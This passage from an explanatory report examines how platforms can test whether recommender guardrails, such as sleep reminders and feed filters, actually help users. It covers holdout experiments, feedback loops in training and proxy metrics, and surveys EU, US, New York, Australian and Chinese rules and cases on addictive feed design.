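| Calorie counting | 0.80 | 0.30 | 6.0% | −5.20 |
| Baking | 0.79 | 0.05 | 1.05% | −0.26 |

A system that treats preferences as fixed recommends calorie counting because the user is more likely to click on it. Updating the user's profile and optimizing again does not solve the problem, because *λ* drops out of each new calculation too. The paper proves that alternating between these two steps can score arbitrarily far below the best policy. Routine retraining is similar, so an operator should not expect it to correct the mistake.

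The paper also tested the idea on simulated users based on real film ratings, counting a film as harmful if its parental rating was "severe" in any category. A method that accounted for changing tastes reduced harmful choices by 15% to 31%, depending on the genre, compared with the fixed-preference method. For science fiction, harmful choices fell from 5.4% to 3.7% of all choices, while clicks on recommendations rose from 74.9% to 81.2%.

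In this model, a fixed penalty doesn't change the recommendations, so it cannot increase harm. The result also assumes that the recommender already filters out every harmful item and knows each user's tastes exactly. It is weak evidence about demoting harmful posts that do appear in a feed, which clearly reduced exposure in the Facebook test described by Kalimeris and colleagues. But it does show a weakness in monitoring only the feed, which contains no harmful items under either policy in the table. The operator has to look at what users search for or watch outside their recommendations.

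### Keeping a group without the guardrail

To detect failures like these, an operator can withhold the guardrail from a small random group of users, called a holdout, and keep comparing them with everyone else. Long tests are expensive and may not be worth it for most product changes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of experts from 15 platforms, who agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. In a Netflix analysis of 200 tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

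Guardrails are more likely to be exceptions, because the known reversals are concentrated in a few areas, including changes to content quality and relevance. For example, when Facebook began to send only the most relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. Even without a reversal, a short test can badly underestimate an effect. Participants in the workshop reported that the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, a test would measure about 15% of the final effect after one week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months.

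The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls for continuous holdouts of at least 12 months, with published results and independent audits. But *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, warns that companies end most long-term holdouts without learning anything from them. The operator should therefore write down the question, the main outcome and the end date before the test begins.

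The holdout should receive every app update except the guardrail, or the comparison will also measure the effects of a year of other product changes. The operator should draw the holdout from all registered accounts. Sigerson and colleagues note that short experiments contain too many highly active users and can miss people who are away. Luo and colleagues sampled only users who were active on the first day, so their results may not apply to occasional users.

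After several months, the operator can remove the guardrail for a random subset of the users who have it. For example, if people who never had it spend 20 minutes a night on the app, those who still have it spend 15, and those who have lost it spend 18, the guardrail reduces nightly use by five minutes while it is active and by two minutes after it is removed. If use instead rises above 20 minutes after removal, the guardrail may have only postponed the viewing, or it may have changed what the system learned in a way that now works against the user.

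As an effect fades, detecting it takes many more users. By the simple formula used earlier, detecting the sleep campaign's effect on late-night use would have taken about 3,000 users per group in the first week and about 57,000 in week eight.

A holdout is hard to justify for some guardrails. An operator with good reason to think a filter protects people from self-harm videos should not remove it for a year to find out how well it works. The operator can instead compare two versions of the filter, or introduce an improvement in stages and compare the users who have it with those still waiting.

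### Results for the people at risk

The sleep campaign also shows why an operator needs separate results for the people it most wants to protect. Among users who had not been on the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the boosted group. The difference was only marginally significant, but it suggests that the reminders may have discouraged some people from using the app late. These users made up a third of the sample, so the overall increase must have come from those who already stayed up, whom the campaign was meant to help.

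The published analysis has no separate results for teenagers, who may find it hardest to stop. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that adolescents often report using social media late at night and losing track of time. It wants platforms to measure and disclose the harm their recommenders cause to at-risk groups. To measure this, an operator has to define the groups using information from before the guardrail was introduced. If it defines heavy users by their behavior during the test, the guardrail will affect who belongs to the group, and the comparison will no longer be between randomly assigned users.

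### Controlling what the system learns

A recommender normally trains on data from all users, including both groups in an experiment. Suppose celebrity videos make up 2% of normal viewing, and a guardrail raises this to 4% for half of all users. Celebrity videos then make up 3% of the shared training data, and the next model trained on it serves both groups. In the extreme case, the two groups' feeds become identical and the experiment shows no difference, although the guardrail has changed everyone's recommendations.

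*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) found evidence of this kind of interference in a recommender with millions of users. Luo and colleagues expect it was small in their experiment, because only 10% of users received the boost and each user's feed depends mostly on their own history. Any interference would have made the control group more like the boosted group, so the true effect may be larger than they measured.

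One remedy is to train a separate model for each group on its own data. But a model trained on less data is usually worse, which is a serious problem when the holdout is only 1% or 2% of users. An operator could then mistake harm from a poor model for harm from having no guardrail. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes training each model on all the data, weighted to match the mix it would have had if every user had been in its group. This works only if the weights are accurate.

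The operator can also test whether a guardrail backfires because the system learns from users' reactions to it. In the sleep campaign, the platform could have shown reminders to two random groups and deleted the second group's reactions to them from the training data and the history that the ranking model reads. If late-night use had risen only in the first group, learning would be the likely cause. If it had risen equally in both, the cause would more likely be the viewers themselves or later reactions that the system still recorded. Someone who stays up because of a reminder watches many other videos afterwards, and these also affect the recommendations. A stricter test would freeze the second group's model and stored histories for a few days.

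Until an operator has run such a test, it seems sensible to keep users' reactions to protective messages out of training. The operator could also show a reminder as a plain notice outside the feed, where the system does not treat watching it to the end as a sign that the user wants more similar content.

### Deciding when to stop

Checking a holdout every week produces false alarms, just as testing many outcomes does. With 52 independent checks at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 93%. Weekly results from the same people are not independent, so the real probability would be lower, but still far above 5%. A simple and cautious solution is to divide the 5% equally among the planned checks, which gives each weekly check a threshold of about 0.1%, or 3.3 standard errors. The sleep campaign's effect on late-night use would easily have crossed this threshold in its first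 week.

The rule should specify which outcome triggers it and who must act, because a guardrail that backfires may look like good news to the rest of the company. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to discover unmet demand, but acknowledge that this conflicts with the aim of improving well-being. Without a rule agreed in advance, a manager could keep the reminders because they increase viewing.

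The operator should keep measuring after it stops a guardrail. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams usually end experiments early when the effects are very large, so companies have less long-term evidence about their worst mistakes than about their modest successes. In the sleep campaign, more than half of the increase in late-night use had disappeared by the second week after the campaign ended, but a quarter remained in week eight.

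### Watching the proxy

Sleep is hard to measure, so an operator will usually monitor a proxy, such as minutes on the app after midnight. A proxy that predicted the real outcome in past experiments can stop predicting it once teams start to optimize the proxy. One workshop participant gave an example from engagement. Suppose use on day 7 has predicted use on day 60 in the past. A team can raise day-7 use by sending a notification every seven days, but then it no longer predicts day-60 use.

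A team could do the same with a sleep guardrail. If its target is fewer minutes of use after 1 a.m., it can meet the target by making the feed more compelling at midnight, so that users have watched enough by 1 a.m. The metric would improve, but users would go to bed no earlier than before, or would lie awake for longer.

The operator therefore needs at least one outcome that no team is rewarded for and no model trains on. Every few months, it could ask a random sample of users from both groups when they fell asleep and whether they had meant to stay up. If late-night minutes fall in the group with the guardrail but both groups give the same answers about sleep, the operator should stop using the minutes as evidence that the guardrail works.

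## What laws and courts require of platforms

Some of the checks described so far are now legal duties. The European Union requires the largest platforms to look for and limit harm that their recommenders may cause. In the United States, a jury has held two companies liable for features that keep young people watching. New York and China have passed rules about recommendation feeds, and Australia has proposed one. Few of these rules specify how a platform should measure whether its users are better off.

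### The Digital Services Act

The EU's strictest duties apply to "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 of the *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires them to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year and before releasing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, and foreseeable harm to rights such as privacy and free expression. An unofficial copy of the act in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* shows that the assessment must cover the design of the recommender and that platforms must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. Article 35 requires platforms to take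 reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks.

Because the act covers foreseeable harm, a platform can't wait for proof that its feed has made someone ill. But the act doesn't specify a baseline for measuring risk. If a risk stems from a service's design, a different design would reduce it, so the natural test is a randomized comparison of two designs or, for a safeguard, a holdout group of users who don't receive it. Neither article explicitly requires such experiments, so a platform could submit a description of its risks and a list of its safeguards, and regulators would have to argue that this was not diligent enough.

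The act also requires very large platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on profiling, according to a European Parliament summary. Profiling means using personal data to predict things about someone, such as their interests. A chronological feed of followed accounts and a list of the country's most popular videos would probably both qualify, although they could affect users very differently. Outsiders can check part of this duty without the platform's help by giving two accounts different viewing histories, switching both to the unprofiled feed, and seeing whether the histories still influence what appears. This test would not show whether the option benefits users.

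Researchers need internal data to study effects on users. Article 40 lets them apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status, which gives them access to platform data for studying systemic risks and the measures against them. Under a second route, the text published by the Council of the EU requires platforms to give researchers who meet certain conditions access to data that is already public on the platform, without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. Public data can show what people posted, but usually not what a particular user saw. Vetted researchers could ask for records of exposure or the results of past experiments, but they cannot use Article 40 to make a platform run a new experiment.

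Each platform must also pay for an independent audit and publish its risk assessment, its safeguards and the audit report within three months of receiving that report. It may remove confidential information from the public version, as long as it sends regulators the full version and its reasons for the removals. Outsiders might therefore read that a safeguard works without seeing the supporting numbers.

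The act requires the company to have a compliance team independent of its operations. The team's head reports directly to top management and can't be dismissed without its approval. This could help when a guardrail backfires in a profitable way, as the sleep reminders did, because someone outside the product team would be in a position to object.

### The European cases against TikTok and Meta

In 2026, the European Commission, which enforces these duties for very large platforms, announced three sets of preliminary findings on addictive or harmful feed design. A company under investigation can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can issue a non-compliance decision only after these steps, and that decision can carry a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

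The first findings are in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The second set, in the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), makes similar allegations against Meta, and The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* gives more detail. The third set is in the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, and the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* gives a fuller account.

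| Date | Service | Alleged problem | Changes the Commission suggests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 6 | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalized recommender | Disable infinite scroll over time; add effective breaks, including at night; adapt the recommender | Preliminary finding |
| July 10 | Instagram and Facebook | The same features | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default; add effective breaks; rank less for engagement | Preliminary finding |
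| November 6 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image | Rely more on stated preferences; stop using viewing time as a signal; improve controls; test the algorithm regularly | Preliminary finding |

In its February findings, the Commission faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. According to TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*, a Commission spokesman said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok, and that it is the most-used platform after midnight among those aged 13 to 18. These figures justify investigating, but they don't show how much of that time the design causes. To find out, TikTok could turn off autoplay for a random group of teenagers.

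The Commission also considers TikTok's time limits ineffective because they are easy to dismiss. This is consistent with the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which limits reduced use but most participants could not override them immediately. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

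The November findings concern the feedback loop described earlier, in which the system treats repeated viewing of videos, such as those about weight loss, as a sign of interest. Pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, because the system gives more weight to viewing time.

If TikTok stopped using viewing time, it would no longer recommend more such videos because a distressed user lingered on one. But likes would still feed the loop, and the Commission blames them too, so regular testing is the more important demand. TikTok could have automated accounts watch weight-loss videos and press "not interested", then count how many more appear in the next hundred recommendations. Outsiders could run the same test.

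TikTok rejects these findings too. It said in a statement quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The test with automated accounts would measure how much control the button gives.

The Commission's legal theory may also fail. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable and the announcement partly symbolic. The Meta case was still open at the end of November, according to DPA's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. Meta's commitments that week settled a separate dispute about reporting illegal posts. A 6% fine could exceed €12 billion.

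### The Los Angeles verdict

Unlike the Digital Services Act, which deals with risks to the public, an American injury case concerns one person. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, or Kaley, blamed the platforms for a childhood addiction that, by her account, left her in worse mental health. In March 2026, after a five-week trial, a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share is $4.2 million and the share of Google, which owns YouTube, is $1.8 million, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

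The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. AP (2026) reported that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and YouTube followed within a week. The jury's verdict therefore stands for now, but an appeals court could still rule differently on the law.

A federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided it by focusing on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. A recommender is harder to separate from what users post. Autoplay works the same way whatever the next video is, but a rabbit hole consists of other people's videos that the system has selected, so a ruling against autoplay would not necessarily cover a harmful sequence of recommendations.

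The verdict also doesn't measure harm. Nobody can observe how Kaley would have grown up without Instagram and YouTube, so the jury had to judge from testimony and documents. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and other juries may judge differently.

### An auditor for Meta's teenage accounts

A separate federal case led to more specific duties. On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to pay a coalition of American states up to about $17 billion over ten years and to change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta denies the states' allegations, and the settlement sets no legal precedent.

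Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across both apps and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. They can also choose a feed that is not personalized. Making the limit a default matters because few people turn on optional tools. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* reports that 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, according to an internal document shown at trial.

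An independent auditor will assess whether Meta has introduced these features and whether they work, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026). Judging whether they work will be much harder. Time on Instagram will almost certainly fall if the app closes after two hours, but some teenagers may move to TikTok or register as adults. The auditor will also have no comparison group if Meta makes every change for all teenagers at once. If Meta instead introduced the limits to teenagers in random order over a few months, the auditor could ask those with the limits and those still without them about sleep and total screen time, and compare their answers.

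Meta says that the plan's success depends on other platforms following it. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the daily limit would drop to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agreed to similar steps. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. The states can enforce this term directly, so Meta now has a legal reason to test a feature before advertising it.

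### Rules about the feed itself

Under New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, a platform needs a parent's consent to give a user under 18 a feed that selects or ranks posts using information about that user or their device. The act makes some exceptions, for example for accounts the user has chosen to follow. It also restricts notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. These restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, a draft of which came out in September 2025.

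Australia's proposal would instead give people a right to opt out of algorithmic feeds. It is not yet law.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, go further as written than either. They forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and require platforms to review their algorithms regularly. Users must be able to turn off personalized recommendations and delete the labels the system uses to describe them. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government.

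| Rule | What a platform would have to measure | Implied baseline | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Users' ages, and whether a minor's data affects the ranking | A feed that ignores the minor's past behavior | The attorney general; researchers with test accounts, in part |
| Australia (proposed) | Whether users can find the opt-out and whether it works | A feed without algorithmic ranking | Anyone with an account could test the switch |
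| China | Whether the algorithm causes addiction or excessive spending | None stated | Mainly the government |

A platform could comply with New York's act without knowing whether minors sleep better. But researchers could use the age limit to study the act's effects by comparing people just under 18 with people just over 18, who are alike in most ways but could receive different feeds. This would work best for effects that appear quickly, since those just over 18 would have had the restricted feed until recently.

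The experiment on X suggests that an opt-out may do little for people who still follow accounts they found through a ranked feed. An Australian law would protect more people if it required platforms to offer the choice when people open an account and to let existing users review whom they follow.

China's ban on addictive algorithms is the only one of the three rules that concerns an effect on users, but without a baseline it is hard to say when a platform has broken it. Visible safeguards are a poor substitute for measurement. The celebrity sleep reminders, which ran two months after the rules took effect, would have satisfied an inspector who only counted them, but comparison with the control group showed that late-night use went up.

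### What the platforms object to

The companies mainly dispute causation. Before the Los Angeles trial, they argued that the plaintiffs had too little evidence that the platforms' designs directly caused depression, eating disorders and other harms (Mekelburg and Spoto, *Meta, ByteDance, Google, Snap to face trial over youth addiction claims*). Kuhl let the case go to a jury. After the verdict, Meta said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

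A platform can be liable for harm that has complex causes, since a substantial factor need not be the only one. The objection that the causes are complex does have some scientific support, because most trials have found small average effects and few have isolated the effect of ranking. It is less persuasive coming from the platforms, which can randomize feeds for millions of people and already do so to improve engagement. A regulator could reasonably expect a company that disputes the harm to test for it in such an experiment and publish the result.

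Companies also argue that the US First Amendment protects the ordering of posts as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted this argument for feeds that apply a platform's own standards about content. It left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond solely to users' behavior. A time limit or a ban on autoplay is easier to defend than a rule about topics, because it applies regardless of what the posts say.

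A European Commission spokesman said that the Commission does not look at individual content under the Digital Services Act, but the November findings specifically cite videos on particular subjects. A filter strict enough to break up rabbit holes about body image might also hide videos by people recovering from eating disorders. Article 34 of the Act lists harm to free expression among the risks that platforms must assess, so TikTok would have to assess that risk too.

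Rules against personalization can remove something users value. Google's spokesman described YouTube as a place where people come to watch live sports, podcasts and their favorite creators, and a feed that uses no data about a viewer would be worse at finding these. An opt-out largely avoids this problem because people who like their recommendations can keep them, but New York's act lets minors keep theirs only if a parent consents. An unranked feed can also have other drawbacks. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, showed users more content from untrustworthy sources. A law that makes such a feed the default should therefore require platforms to report what people see in it, as well as how long they stay.
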